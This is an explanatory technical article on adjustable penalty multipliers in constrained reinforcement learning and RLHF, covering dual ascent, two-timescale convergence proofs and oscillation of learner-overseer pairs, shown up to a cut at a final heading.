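# Penalties That Adjust More Slowly Than the Learner: Two-Timescale Oversight in Reinforcement Learning and RLHF

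## Penalties adjusted during training

Reinforcement learning scores a system's actions with a numerical reward and makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Often the reward leaves out something the designers want to limit, such as collisions, wasted energy or unsafe answers. A common remedy is to measure that quantity separately, multiply it by a weight, and subtract the result from the reward as a penalty. The weight can stay fixed or change during training, rising when the measured quantity is too high and falling when it is low.

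When the penalty weight changes during training, the system being trained (the learner) and whatever sets the penalty (the overseer) respond to each other. The overseer can be a formula, a controller, or a group of people. In most schemes it changes more slowly than the learner, and their relative speed strongly affects whether the two stabilize.

### The constrained problem and its price

A policy is the learner's rule for choosing actions: in each situation it gives every available action a probability. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and θ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training changes. A policy with parameters θ earns an average total reward J_R(θ) and runs up an average total cost J_C(θ), where the cost is the quantity to keep down. The cost limit d is the level that this average should not exceed. In the simulated robot tasks of Ray, Achiam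 and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, a robot earns reward for reaching a goal and incurs a cost of 1 at every time step in which it does something unsafe, such as touching a fragile object. The designer chooses d. The constrained problem is then:

maximise J_R(θ) subject to J_C(θ) ≤ d

The limit applies to an average, so a policy can respect it and still have some bad episodes.

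OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced those robot tasks, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine at the start and trips pay well enough, the car may earn more by driving recklessly, even after fines. The designer can instead fix an acceptable collision rate and adjust the fine during training until the car meets it.

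The fine has a standard mathematical form, the Lagrangian:

L(θ, λ) = J_R(θ) − λ (J_C(θ) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of cost. The difference J_C − d is the size of the violation when it is positive, and the learner is below the limit when it is negative.

Suppose the overseer holds λ fixed while the learner trains until its score stops improving. The resulting policy is the settled response to λ, and its score is g(λ), the largest value L can take for that λ. Any policy within the limit has J_C − d ≤ 0, so the penalty term never lowers its score, and g(λ) is at least as high as the best reward available within the limit. Each λ therefore gives an upper bound on that reward, and the overseer wants the λ that gives the lowest one. Paternain and colleagues proved in 2019 that, in constrained reinforcement learning, the lowest upper bound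 equals the best reward available within the limit. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) cites this result as the theoretical justification for using λ at all.

To lower the ceiling, the overseer needs its slope. A change in λ also shifts the settled response, which looks like a complication. But the settled response is a maximum, and near a maximum a small change in θ makes no first-order difference to L. Only the direct effect of λ remains, so the slope of g is −(J_C − d), measured at the settled response. This is Danskin's theorem, and *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) invokes it for exactly this purpose, to justify treating the policy as a constant in the multiplier update. A step downhill, with a floor at zero, gives the rule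 known as dual ascent:

λ ← max(0, λ + α (J_C − d))

Here α is the overseer's step size. The term "ascent" comes from textbooks that minimise the original objective and therefore maximise the companion one. Tibshirani's lecture slides, *Dual Ascent*, interpret the rule as setting a price for a shared resource. The price rises when the resource is over-used, falls when it is under-used, and never goes below zero.

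The overseer adjusts λ in steps because jumping straight to the best value for the current policy would switch the penalty between zero and its maximum each time the cost crossed the limit d, even with perfect measurements. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with the policy held fixed, the best multiplier is zero whenever the cost is below d and the largest permitted value whenever the cost is above it.

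### Three updates by hand

A single number θ describes how hurriedly the car drives. The car earns 10θ − θ²/2 and has θ collisions per thousand trips, against a limit of 4. Earnings peak at θ = 10 with no fine, and a fine of λ per collision moves the peak to θ = 10 − λ, which is the settled response. The overseer starts at λ = 0 with α = 0.5 and waits for the car to settle before each update.

1. The car has 10 collisions, 6 over the limit. The fine becomes 0 + 0.5 × 6 = 3.
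2. The car settles at 7 collisions, 3 over. The fine becomes 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5.
3. The car settles at 5.5 collisions, 1.5 over. The fine becomes 4.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 5.25, and collisions fall to 4.75.

The car stays over the limit throughout, but the excess halves with each update as λ approaches 6, the value at which the car has exactly 4 collisions. At that point, raising the limit slightly would increase earnings at a rate of 6 per additional collision. If the limit had been 12, the first update would have pushed λ below zero, and the floor would have kept it at 0.

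The derivation assumed that the learner settles completely between updates to λ. In real training, a neural network is usually still changing when the next update comes, so the cost is measured on a policy that hasn't finished adapting to the current λ. Two-timescale convergence proofs handle this by making λ change so slowly that the learner has effectively always settled.

### Why the weight moves at all

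The 6 in the toy case can be calculated by hand, but in a real task the curves that yield it are unknown until somebody has trained the system. Ray and colleagues write that a designer has no way to determine, before running the algorithm, which trade-off weight will produce a desired level of safety. The designer has to find it by trial and error, with a full training run for each trial. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give the example of a network that had to end training with at least half its parameters removed. A bisection search over fixed trade-off weights took seven training runs to find an acceptable one.

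A weight that works in one task can also fail badly in another. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained simulated robots to move while keeping average motor torque under 25%. With a fixed weight of 0.1, the HalfCheetah robot's reward fell to −0.4, from 2989.5 with no penalty, while the Humanoid robot still exceeded the limit at 28.5% torque. Their adjusted multiplier brought the Humanoid down to 24.3%. It left HalfCheetah slightly over the limit at 26.7%, but still usable, with a reward of 1547.1.

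Spoor and colleagues studied this dependence more thoroughly. They trained policies at 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight tasks, repeating the training ten times, and found that the best weight varied with the task and, within a task, with the cost limit. Even a weight chosen from such a sweep could miss the limit by a wide margin. On a task where a robot drives in circles, the weight chosen for a limit of 25 produced an average cost of 4.75, which was much more cautious than required, while dual ascent produced 19.94. But no method was consistently best across the eight tasks, and the ranking changed with the cost limit.

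Part of the trouble is that the right weight depends on the units of the cost. Only the product of weight and cost enters the learner's objective, so if the cost is halved, the weight must double to keep the penalty the same. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) confirms this pattern in a small grid world, where the learner needed a larger weight to behave about as safely when the cost of falling into a hole was lower.

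An adjusted multiplier still requires choosing a step size, α, but this was easier than choosing a fixed weight in a test by Ramirez and colleagues. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to reach 70%. They tried 20 values spanning six orders of magnitude, each once as a fixed weight and once as a step size. None of the fixed weights hit the target, while 15 of the step sizes did. The researchers concede that a finer grid might well contain a fixed weight that works. The five smallest step sizes failed because the multiplier grew too slowly to reach the required value before training ended. A fixed penalty is the limiting case in which the step size is zero.

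One small classification task is not enough to settle the question for reinforcement learning, where α is often more troublesome. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, warns that a large α or a large initial λ may reduce reward and that small values may let the learner break the limit. *LOCU* (2026), a paper on training under several constraints at once, also describes training as sensitive to the starting multiplier and to the relative step sizes of learner and overseer. Ramirez and colleagues themselves think a fixed penalty may be the better choice when the quantity is a soft preference with no real threshold.

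### Four things "slow" can mean

The timescale ratio is the overseer's speed of adjustment divided by the learner's. Which of the two is slower depends on how far the policy moves in each round of training and how much the cost changes with it, so the step sizes alone don't determine the ratio. In the experiments of Spoor and colleagues, the multiplier's step size was 0.035 and the learner's was 0.0003, a more than hundredfold difference. But the two step sizes are in different units and are applied at different frequencies. OmniSafe, which they used, updates the multiplier λ once per round, while the learner could make up to roughly 400 small updates in that time, from 20 passes over 20,000 steps of experience in batches of 1,024.

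Four separate choices can make an overseer slow:

- *A small step size.* Each update moves λ only a little.
- *Rare updates.* λ stands still for a stretch and then takes a full step.
- *A late measurement.* The overseer acts on the cost of an earlier policy. The delay is the number of updates by which the measurement lags behind the learner's present behaviour.
- *Averaging.* The overseer acts on the mean of several past measurements instead of the newest.

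Practical systems combine several ways of slowing the penalty's adjustment. *Autonomous Adaptive Solver Selection for Chemistry Integration via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a step size of 0.001 and updates the penalty weight λ at the end of an episode or only every several episodes. *Goal-Oriented Bundle Management and Flow Control for Deep-Space Communications via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averages the cost over all episodes completed since the last update. It changes λ after that round's policy updates, so the new value affects only data that the learner collects later.

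The four behave differently in the toy car example. In the table, the car settles fully within each round, and it was already having 10 collisions before the first round. λ starts at 0, and its right value is 6. α is 0.5 except in the small-step column.

| Round | λ with no slowing | Small step (α = 0.1) | Update every third round | Measurement one round late | Mean of last two measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
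| 1 | 3.00 | 0.60 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 1.14 | 0 | 6.00 | 5.25 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 1.63 | 3.00 | 7.50 | 6.19 |
| 4 | 5.63 | 2.06 | 3.00 | 7.50 | 6.33 |
| 5 | 5.81 | 2.46 | 3.00 | 6.75 | 6.20 |
| 6 | 5.91 | 2.81 | 4.50 | 6.00 | 6.07 |

Small steps and rare updates both delay the arrival at 6, and neither overshoots here. They would differ more if the learner needed several rounds to settle. Rare updates would give it that time, so the overseer would measure something close to the settled response. With small, frequent updates, the overseer would keep measuring a policy that is still changing and would rely on each error being small.

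Lateness, by contrast, makes the multiplier overshoot. The multiplier reaches 6 sooner than with no slowing, then continues to 7.5, because the overseer is still reacting to collisions that the car has already stopped having. At 7.5, the car has 2.5 collisions where 4 were allowed. Averaging causes a milder overshoot, since an average of past measurements is partly out of date, but it also reduces noise, because the mean of two independent noisy measurements has half the variance of one. Lengthening the averaging window to steady the overseer, without changing α, may therefore make the overshoot worse.

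### Language models: KL divergence and RLHF

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a language model with policy π_θ and a reference model π_ref, usually the same model before reinforcement learning, the divergence is the average of log(π_θ(y) / π_ref(y)) over answers y drawn from π_θ. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. Suppose the reference model gives each of two possible answers a probability of 50%. A trained model that gives them 80% and 20% has a divergence of about 0.19, and one that gives them 99% and 1% has a divergence of about 0.64. Because the average is over the trained model's own answers, a training program can estimate it from text the model already generates during training.

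*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that reinforcement learning is now used to fine-tune large language models, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually, people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences as a score. The language model then trains to earn high scores, minus a penalty of β times its KL divergence from the reference model, where β is the KL coefficient. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to what people compared. On very different text, the language model can find answers that score well but read badly.

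This setting has three kinds of overseer. The first is an update rule for λ, which works as it does for the car but with a learned measure of harm as the cost; Safe RLHF is the best-known example. The second is a KL controller, which raises β when the measured divergence is above a target and lowers it when the divergence is below. This is close to dual ascent with divergence as the cost. The third is a reward model that developers periodically retrain on fresh human judgements of the learner's recent answers. Retraining can change which answers lose points even if every penalty weight stays the same. It is also slow, both because updates are rare and because each one relies on judgements of answers from a policy that may have changed since.

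## Why convergence proofs make the penalty slow

The slope that dual ascent follows is correct only if the learner has settled before λ changes. Meeting this condition exactly requires nested loops, which Prashanth (2018) describes in *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* for a problem that limits the average cost of the worst outcomes. The innermost loop runs the current policy for several episodes and adds up the costs. The middle loop uses these totals to improve the policy while λ stays fixed. The outermost loop changes λ only after the other two have converged, so each change requires a full training run.

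Two-timescale stochastic approximation achieves nearly the same effect in a single loop. The policy and λ both change at every update, but λ's steps keep shrinking relative to the policy's.

Stochastic approximation, which Robbins and Monro introduced in 1951, is a way to find where a quantity equals zero from noisy measurements. It makes repeated small corrections in the direction that each measurement indicates. The overseer applies it to the violation, and the learner applies it to the gradient of L, written ∇_θ L. The gradient points in the direction of change in θ that raises L fastest, and it is zero at a peak.

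### Step sizes that shrink at different rates

Let a_k be the learner's step size at update k, and b_k the overseer's. The two updates are:

θ_{k+1} = θ_k + a_k (∇_θ L(θ_k, λ_k) + noise)

λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + b_k (J_C(θ_k) − d + noise))

The proofs place three requirements on the step sizes:

- Σ a_k = ∞ and Σ b_k = ∞
- Σ a_k² < ∞ and Σ b_k² < ∞
- b_k / a_k → 0

Step sizes with an infinite sum allow λ to move any distance. If the overseer used step sizes of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they would add up to 1. With a violation of at most 6, λ could never rise past 6, even if its right value were 60.

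A finite sum of squared step sizes b_k² keeps the noise from accumulating. If each measurement has an independent error with variance σ², update k adds b_k²σ² to the variance of λ. When the sum is finite, the total variance added after update k approaches zero as k grows. Borkar (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive Control, Single Controller Games and Linear Programming*, notes that this requirement serves only to control noise, and drops it for a version of the problem in which every quantity is computed exactly.

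Steps of a_k = k^−0.6 and b_k = 1/k meet all the requirements. Their ratio is k^−0.4, which falls slowly:

| Update k | Learner's step a_k | Overseer's step b_k | Ratio b_k/a_k | Sum of learner's steps | Sum of overseer's steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.063 | 0.01 | 0.158 | 13.9 | 5.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.0040 | 0.0001 | 0.025 | 97.6 | 9.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00025 | 0.000001 | 0.004 | 626 | 14.4 |

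The overseer's step is about a sixth of the learner's at update 100 and a fortieth at update 10,000. Other exponents also work, as long as both are above 0.5 and at most 1, and the overseer's is larger. An exponent of 0.5 or below would make the sum of the squared steps infinite, and one above 1 would make the sum of the steps finite.

### One process, two equations

The proof measures time separately for the learner and the overseer by adding up each one's step sizes. After 10,000 updates, the learner's elapsed time is 97.6 and the overseer's is 9.8. Most of the noise cancels out over many small steps, so the updates stay close to the smooth curve given by a differential equation. The analysis can therefore replace each update rule with a differential equation.

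Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, show why λ drops out of the learner's equation. They rewrite the slow update in terms of the fast step size. Leaving aside the floor at zero, this gives:

λ_{k+1} = λ_k + a_k · (b_k/a_k) · (J_C(θ_k) − d + noise)

The factor b_k/a_k tends to zero, so over any fixed stretch of the learner's clock λ eventually moves a negligible distance. The learner's path follows an equation in which λ is a constant:

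dθ/dt = ∇_θ L(θ, λ)

This path ends at the settled response to λ, written θ*(λ).

On the overseer's clock, the learner moves faster and faster. One unit of overseer time that starts at update 100 lasts until about update 272, and the learner's clock advances by 7.8 in that period. A unit that starts at update 10,000 lasts until about update 27,000, and the learner's clock advances by 49. The learner therefore has more and more time to settle while λ changes by a given amount. In the limit, the overseer's equation can use the cost of the settled response in place of the cost of the current policy:

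dλ/ds = J_C(θ*(λ)) − d

Here s is time on the overseer's clock. Borkar (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, calls the slow variable "quasi-static" relative to the fast one, and the fast variable "quasi-equilibrated" relative to the slow one. When each equation has a single stable equilibrium, the two variables converge with probability one to the right multiplier λ* and the learner's equilibrium response to it.

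For the car in the previous section, the learner's equation is dθ/dt = 10 − θ − λ. With a fixed fine λ, the car's settled response is 10 − λ collisions. Its distance from that response shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time, so 7.8 units reduce the distance to roughly 0.04% of its initial size. The limit is 4 collisions, so the overseer's equation is dλ/ds = (10 − λ) − 4 = 6 − λ. Its solution approaches 6 from any starting point.

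Without the learner's lag, the overseer's equation is dual ascent, so λ moves in the direction that lowers the upper bound g(λ). For the car, g(λ) = (10 − λ)²/2 + 4λ. This bound falls from 50 at λ = 0 to 32 at λ = 6, and 32 is what the car earns with 4 collisions.

This descent can't get stuck partway, however complicated the policy, because g is shaped like a bowl. For any single policy, L is a straight line as a function of λ. g takes the highest of these lines at each λ, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines always curves upwards. In his 2023 paper, Borkar minimises a cost instead of maximising a reward, which turns the bowl into a hill that the multiplier climbs. But the bowl shape depends on the learner finding the best policy for each λ, since g is the maximum over all policies.

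### The conditions and what they exclude

The strongest requirement is that, for each λ, the learner settles at the same θ*(λ) wherever it starts. This excludes a learner that could settle on either a cautious or a reckless policy under the same penalty, depending on its history. For such a learner, J_C(θ*(λ)) could take more than one value, so the right-hand side of the overseer's equation would not be uniquely defined. Borkar's 2024 paper replaces that side with a set of possible speeds for λ, but convergence to a single point is then no longer guaranteed.

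The proofs also require the settled response to be Lipschitz continuous in λ, meaning that a change in λ moves the settled response by at most a fixed multiple of that change. The car's response meets this condition because each extra unit of fine reduces collisions by one. The condition fails for a learner that switches abruptly from one strategy to another at a critical λ.

Both θ and λ must stay bounded, but λ can grow without bound if no policy can meet the cost limit. For example, if the limit is 4 collisions and no policy gets the car below 5, every update adds at least b_k to λ, and the b_k have an infinite sum. Chow and colleagues assume that some policy stays strictly under the limit. They also cap λ at λ_max and confine the policy parameters to a bounded region. If λ settles at the cap, their algorithm doubles the cap and continues.

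The noise must average zero, given everything that has happened so far, and its variance must not grow too fast as θ and λ grow. This excludes measurements with a consistent bias. If the overseer's collision counter always read one too low, the fine would still settle, but at 5, where the learner has 5 actual collisions, one over the limit.

Even unbiased noise is harder to handle in reinforcement learning than in many other settings, because successive measurements are related. A robot that is close to a fragile object now will probably be close to it a moment later. Mathematicians call such noise Markovian because it comes from a process whose next state depends on its present one.

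### From Borkar's actor-critic to Reward Constrained Policy Optimization

Borkar (2005), in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained Markov decision processes*, applied this approach to reinforcement learning with cost limits. A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of such problems, consists of states, actions, and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. An actor-critic algorithm trains a policy, the actor, together with a critic that estimates how much reward or cost will follow from each state. Borkar analysed the algorithm using several timescales and the envelope theorem from mathematical economics, which serves the same purpose as Danskin's theorem.

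Borkar's algorithm stored its estimates in a lookup table, which is impractical when there are very many states. Bhatnagar (2010), in *An actor–critic algorithm with function approximation for discounted cost constrained Markov decision processes*, replaced the table with function approximation, which computes the estimates for all states from a limited number of adjustable parameters. The new algorithm also handled several cost limits at once.

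*Real-Time Reinforcement Learning of Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Weak Derivatives* (Krishnamurthy and Vázquez Abad, 2018), written in 2004, identified a problem that no choice of speeds removes. The basic method of updating policy and multiplier together requires the desired policy to be a local maximum of L, which it seldom was in the paper's numerical examples. Slowing λ doesn't help, because even with λ fixed at the right value, the learner moves away from any point that isn't a local maximum. Krishnamurthy and Vázquez Abad fixed this by adding a penalty on the square of the violation, which changes the shape of L so that the desired policy becomes a local maximum.

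By 2015, proofs covered more elaborate cost limits but required additional timescales. Chow and colleagues wanted to limit the average cost in the worst few percent of cases, so their algorithm also had to estimate the cost at which those cases begin. It updated this estimate fastest, the policy more slowly, and λ slowest. A version with a critic needed four timescales, again with λ slowest.

Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), the 2018 method that produced the robot torque results in the previous section, has three timescales. The critic updates fastest, then the policy, then λ. RCPO uses a critic because a policy trained only on complete episodes gets noisy feedback. But a critic learns by relating the value of one state to that of the next, and some limits, such as one on average torque, can't be broken down that way. Tessler and colleagues therefore train the policy and critic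 on a substitute, a discounted sum of the costs in which later costs count for less. The overseer still updates λ from the original cost, so the substitute guides the policy but isn't used to judge whether it meets the limit.

Their guarantee for the basic version, which has no critic, relies on the unusual assumption that every local minimum of the cost satisfies the limit. At a local minimum, no small change to the policy reduces the cost. As λ grows, the penalty dominates L and the learner moves towards such a policy. λ stops rising if that policy satisfies the limit, but otherwise no penalty can move the learner away from it, and λ rises without end or stops at its cap. For example, a car at a local minimum with 6 collisions would stay there under any fine, because every small change in its driving would cause more collisions.

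The guarantee for the version with a critic assumes that every local minimum of the discounted substitute satisfies the original limit. For the robots, Tessler and colleagues point to a policy that applies no torque, which satisfies the limit and minimises both the original cost and the substitute. They argue that the guarantee holds if the learner can reach such a policy from any starting point by small improvements. That is plausible for torque, which a robot can always reduce by moving less, but harder to defend for a limit that requires a skill, such as crossing a room without touching anything. When the assumption fails, they say, the algorithm converges only to some stationary policy that may break the limit, and the constraint acts merely as a penalty whose strength can't exceed λ_max.

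The basic design is still in use. *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (2025) presents a three-timescale constrained algorithm that gives the multipliers their own step-size schedule and projects them back into an allowed range after each update.

### Proving that the parameters stay bounded

Most of these proofs either assume that the parameters stay bounded or use caps to keep them bounded. Borkar's original 1997 two-timescale theorem assumed both boundedness and independent noise. Lakshminarayanan and Bhatnagar proved boundedness in 2017, but only for independent noise. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proved boundedness for Markovian noise without caps.

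The proof starts on the fast clock. It shows that the size of the fast parameters x_k never exceeds a fixed multiple of the largest size that the slow parameters y have reached so far:

‖x_k‖ ≤ K (1 + max_{m ≤ k} ‖y_m‖)

Earlier researchers tried to bound the fast parameters by the current size of the slow ones, which is harder to prove. The constant K may differ between runs but is fixed within each run. The rest of the proof is by contradiction. It starts from the assumption that the parameters grow without limit and divides them by the largest size reached so far. The rescaled parameters follow a simplified differential equation that pulls them towards zero. This contradicts the assumed growth, so the parameters must stay bounded, and the two-equation argument then gives convergence.

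Showing that the parameters are bounded on average wouldn't be enough. Mahadevan and colleagues dispute a 2025 proof that inferred from this that they are bounded in every run. Their counterexample is a quantity that equals √k with probability 1/k at step k, and zero otherwise. Its mean square is always 1, but if the steps are independent, non-zero values keep occurring forever and grow without limit.

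The theorem still requires a single, globally stable settled response. The paper applies it to TDC(λ), a method that uses data collected by one policy to estimate how well another would perform. (This λ is unrelated to penalties.) The paper leaves actor-critic algorithms to future work.

Ordinary dual ascent doesn't meet the theorem's conditions when the cost has a maximum, which it usually does. The violation then has a maximum too, so it shrinks towards zero as the proof divides it by an ever larger number. The simplified equation becomes dλ/ds = 0, which doesn't pull λ towards zero. The toy car meets the conditions, if one ignores the floor on λ, but only because its formula allows a negative number of collisions at very high fines. For realistic costs, the proof still needs a cap on λ or a separate argument that λ stays bounded.

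### What the theorems leave out

The theorems describe where training ends up after infinitely many updates, but they don't bound the violations along the way. The toy car exceeds its limit throughout training, even though the theorem applies to it.

They also don't establish how long convergence takes, and it can be impractically long. If each unit of fine reduced the settled number of collisions by 0.1 instead of 1, the right fine would be 60. Suppose the overseer starts at zero with b_k = 1/k, and the learner settles fully and without noise after each update. After 10,000 updates, the fine has reached only about 38 and the car still has 6.2 collisions. Getting within 1% of the right fine takes more than 10^19 updates. Steps of 10/k would solve the problem, but choosing the factor of 10 requires knowing how strongly the learner responds to the penalty. Mahadevan and colleagues likewise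 prove convergence without a rate, though other researchers have derived rates for average error under additional conditions.

Shrinking steps also make the overseer less and less able to adjust the penalty. Steps of 1/k add up to only 2.3 between updates 10,000 and 100,000. If the learner finds a new way to earn reward at higher cost late in training, λ may need far more updates to adjust than it would have needed early on.

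Neural networks usually have many local optima, so they violate the requirement of a single settled response. Chow and colleagues therefore claim only a locally optimal policy, which is better than nearby policies but may be worse than a very different one. λ then descends the upper bound for that neighbourhood of policies, and may reach a value that is wrong for better policies elsewhere. Prashanth notes that finding the global optimum is computationally intractable even when the limit applies to something as simple as the variance of the total reward.

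Finally, practical systems often keep their step sizes constant or nearly so. Krishnamurthy and Vázquez Abad did this to let the algorithm follow an environment that changes over time. Their result is therefore weaker. Over a fixed period, the path of the policy and multiplier approaches the solution of a differential equation as the step size tends to zero. At any nonzero step size, noise keeps the parameters fluctuating around their resting point.

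The experiments with RCPO also depart from the theorem behind it. In the robot tasks, Tessler and colleagues gave the policy a step size of 0.0003 and λ a step size 600 times smaller, 0.0000005. They reduced λ's step size by one part in a billion at a time, or at most 0.1% over a run of a million samples. The theorem assumes that the critic learns fastest of the three, but its step size was half the policy's. Besides HalfCheetah, two of the other five robots finished slightly over the torque limit, at 25.2% and 26%. It isn't clear from these small misses which departure mattered, or whether longer runs would have removed them. But with a constant ratio, the learner's lag behind its settled response may never become negligible, so whether the learner and the penalty settle depends on the size of the ratio and how strongly each reacts to the other.

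## Oscillation and divergence when the speeds are close

A worked example, small enough to solve exactly, shows what can happen when the learner never fully catches up with the penalty. The learner has a single parameter x, a signed cost score: positive values mean costly behaviour, and negative values mean behaviour that is better than neutral. Its reward is x − hx²/2, its cost is x itself, and the cost limit is d. At each step, the learner and the overseer make these updates:

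x ← x + η(1 − hx − λ)

λ ← λ + α(x − d)

Each extra unit of x lowers the reward's slope by h, the reward's curvature, so a larger h makes the learner settle faster. Under a fixed multiplier λ, x settles at (1 − λ)/h, which equals the limit d when λ = 1 − hd. The calculations below use h = 1, η = 0.1 and d = 0.2, so the right multiplier λ* is 0.8. Training starts at λ = 0 and x = 1, where the learner settles without a penalty. The formulas omit the floor that keeps λ from going below zero, but this floor matters only for the fastest overseers.

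### Curvature as friction, the multiplier as a spring

If the steps are small, x and λ approximately follow two differential equations:

dx/dt = η(1 − hx − λ) and dλ/dt = α(x − d)

Let u = x − d be the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second for dλ/dt gives a single equation:

d²u/dt² + ηh · du/dt + ηα · u = 0

A weight on a spring obeys the same equation. The middle term is friction, which comes from the curvature h, and the last term is the spring's pull towards the limit, which comes from the multiplier. The cost can overshoot the limit because λ is a running total of past violations. It rises while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit, and it then keeps pushing the cost lower.

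In 1987, Platt and Barr combined the two equations in this way in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, for neural networks with many parameters. The friction becomes a matrix equal to the curvature of the objective plus λ times the curvature of the constraint. Platt and Barr defined an energy, as in physics, as the sum of a term for the speed of the parameters and a term for the squared violation. If the friction matrix is positive in every direction and the parameters stay bounded, the energy decreases until the constraint holds. This is always so for a quadratic objective with piecewise linear constraints.

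Platt and Barr also noticed that multiplying the constraint by a constant k doesn't change the solution, but does change the path the parameters take to it. As k grows, the parameters begin to oscillate around the constraint, and then the oscillations get faster and convergence takes longer. In the worked example, measuring the cost in units half as large doubles every violation and quadruples the spring's stiffness. A step size that worked before the change of units may therefore cause oscillations afterward.

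In one of their test problems, the network had to recover a codeword from a noisy signal, where each codeword was a grid with exactly one "on" element in every row and column. The objective was linear, so it had no curvature to damp the oscillation, and the basic method kept oscillating. Adding a penalty on the squared violation stopped the oscillation at any strength from 0.02 to 2.0. In the worked example, a penalty of (c/2)(x − d)² raises the curvature from h to h + c without changing λ*, because the penalty's slope is zero at the limit, x = d. Krishnamurthy and Vázquez Abad used the same fix, but to make the desired policy a local maximum.

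### Thresholds for ringing and divergence

A weight on a spring comes to rest without swinging if friction is strong enough, which here means (ηh)² ≥ 4ηα, or:

α ≤ ηh²/4

Under a fixed λ, the learner closes a fraction ηh of its remaining gap at each step. If the learner always settled at once, the overseer would close a fraction α/h of its own gap per step. The timescale ratio is therefore α/(ηh²), and the pair doesn't oscillate as long as the learner is at least four times as fast as the overseer.

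According to the differential equation, the pair eventually settles at any α, provided h is positive. The real updates are less forgiving. With v = λ − λ*, one step of both updates is:

u ← (1 − ηh)u − ηv

v ← v + αu

When this pair oscillates, each step multiplies the size of the swings by √(1 − ηh + ηα). The swings therefore shrink only if α < h, and they grow without bound if α > h. The learner's step size η doesn't affect this condition, because reducing it weakens the damping and the growth by the same proportion. *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (Baelde, 2026) derives both thresholds for a version in which the cost changes by c for each unit of x, where the stability condition becomes αc² < h.

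| Overseer's step α | Timescale ratio | First peak of λ | Lowest x | Period of the swings | Change in their size per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.25 | none; rises to 0.8 | none; falls to 0.2 | none | about −5% in the long run |
| 0.4 | 4 | 2.01, at step 10 | −0.30, at step 16 | 31 steps | −3% |
| 1.2 | 12 | 3.72, at step 5 | −0.68, at step 10 | 18 steps | +1% |

At α = 0.4, the multiplier rises to 2.5 times its correct value before falling, and the cost then drops half a unit below the limit. Each full swing is about 38% as large as the one before. At α = 1.2, the swings grow by 1% per step, which makes each one about 20% larger than the last.

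With the floor at zero restored, the swings at α = 1.2 stay bounded but don't die out. After a large first swing, λ keeps moving between 0 and about 1.7, and x between about −0.06 and 0.44. Baelde found the same effect in a related model, where the floor turned unlimited growth into a lasting cycle. In a real training run, a penalty that swings steadily between zero and some maximum may come from an unstable pair, in which case more training won't stop the swings.

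In the example, λ peaks as the cost crosses the limit, a quarter of a cycle after the cost peaks. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) shows the same lag in a simulated four-legged robot with a cost limit of 200, where the cost and multiplier oscillated throughout training. The lag helps distinguish this oscillation from random noise in the cost, which wouldn't produce such a regular relation. Oscillation also occurs with language models. *RedRFT* (2025) describes training a model to write prompts that provoke toxic answers, with a multiplier limiting how much gibberish the prompts contain. A badly chosen step size made the multiplier oscillate severely and destabilised the training.

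### When the learner has no curvature

With h = 0, there is no friction and the learner has no settled response, so x rises forever if λ stays below 1 and falls forever if λ stays above 1. Under simultaneous updates, each step multiplies the size of the swings by √(1 + ηα). This factor is greater than 1 for every positive step size, so slowing the overseer makes the swings grow more slowly but does not stop their growth.

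In the frictionless differential equation, the pair moves around a closed loop, always heading along the loop's tangent. A finite step along a tangent lands slightly outside the loop, so finite steps move the pair away from the solution. For the simplest such problem, with equal step sizes η, *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) shows that each step multiplies the squared distance from the solution by exactly 1 + η². At η = 0.1, the distance doubles in about 140 steps.

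Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, use this case to argue that the usual updates are risky for language models. The average of the policies produced during training can converge even while the policies themselves keep circling around it. But developers deploy the last iterate, the model as it stands when training stops, which could be at any point on the circle.

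Their example is the worst case, though. The KL penalty that RLHF normally includes gives the objective curvature if the policy's probabilities can be chosen freely. The multiplier has no curvature of its own, but the worked example converges with curvature on the learner's side alone. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proves that this holds generally near a solution, if the two sides are fully coupled and the step sizes suit the problem. It is harder to say whether the curvature survives in a real language model, where the policy is a neural network and the objective is no longer concave in θ.

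### Taking turns

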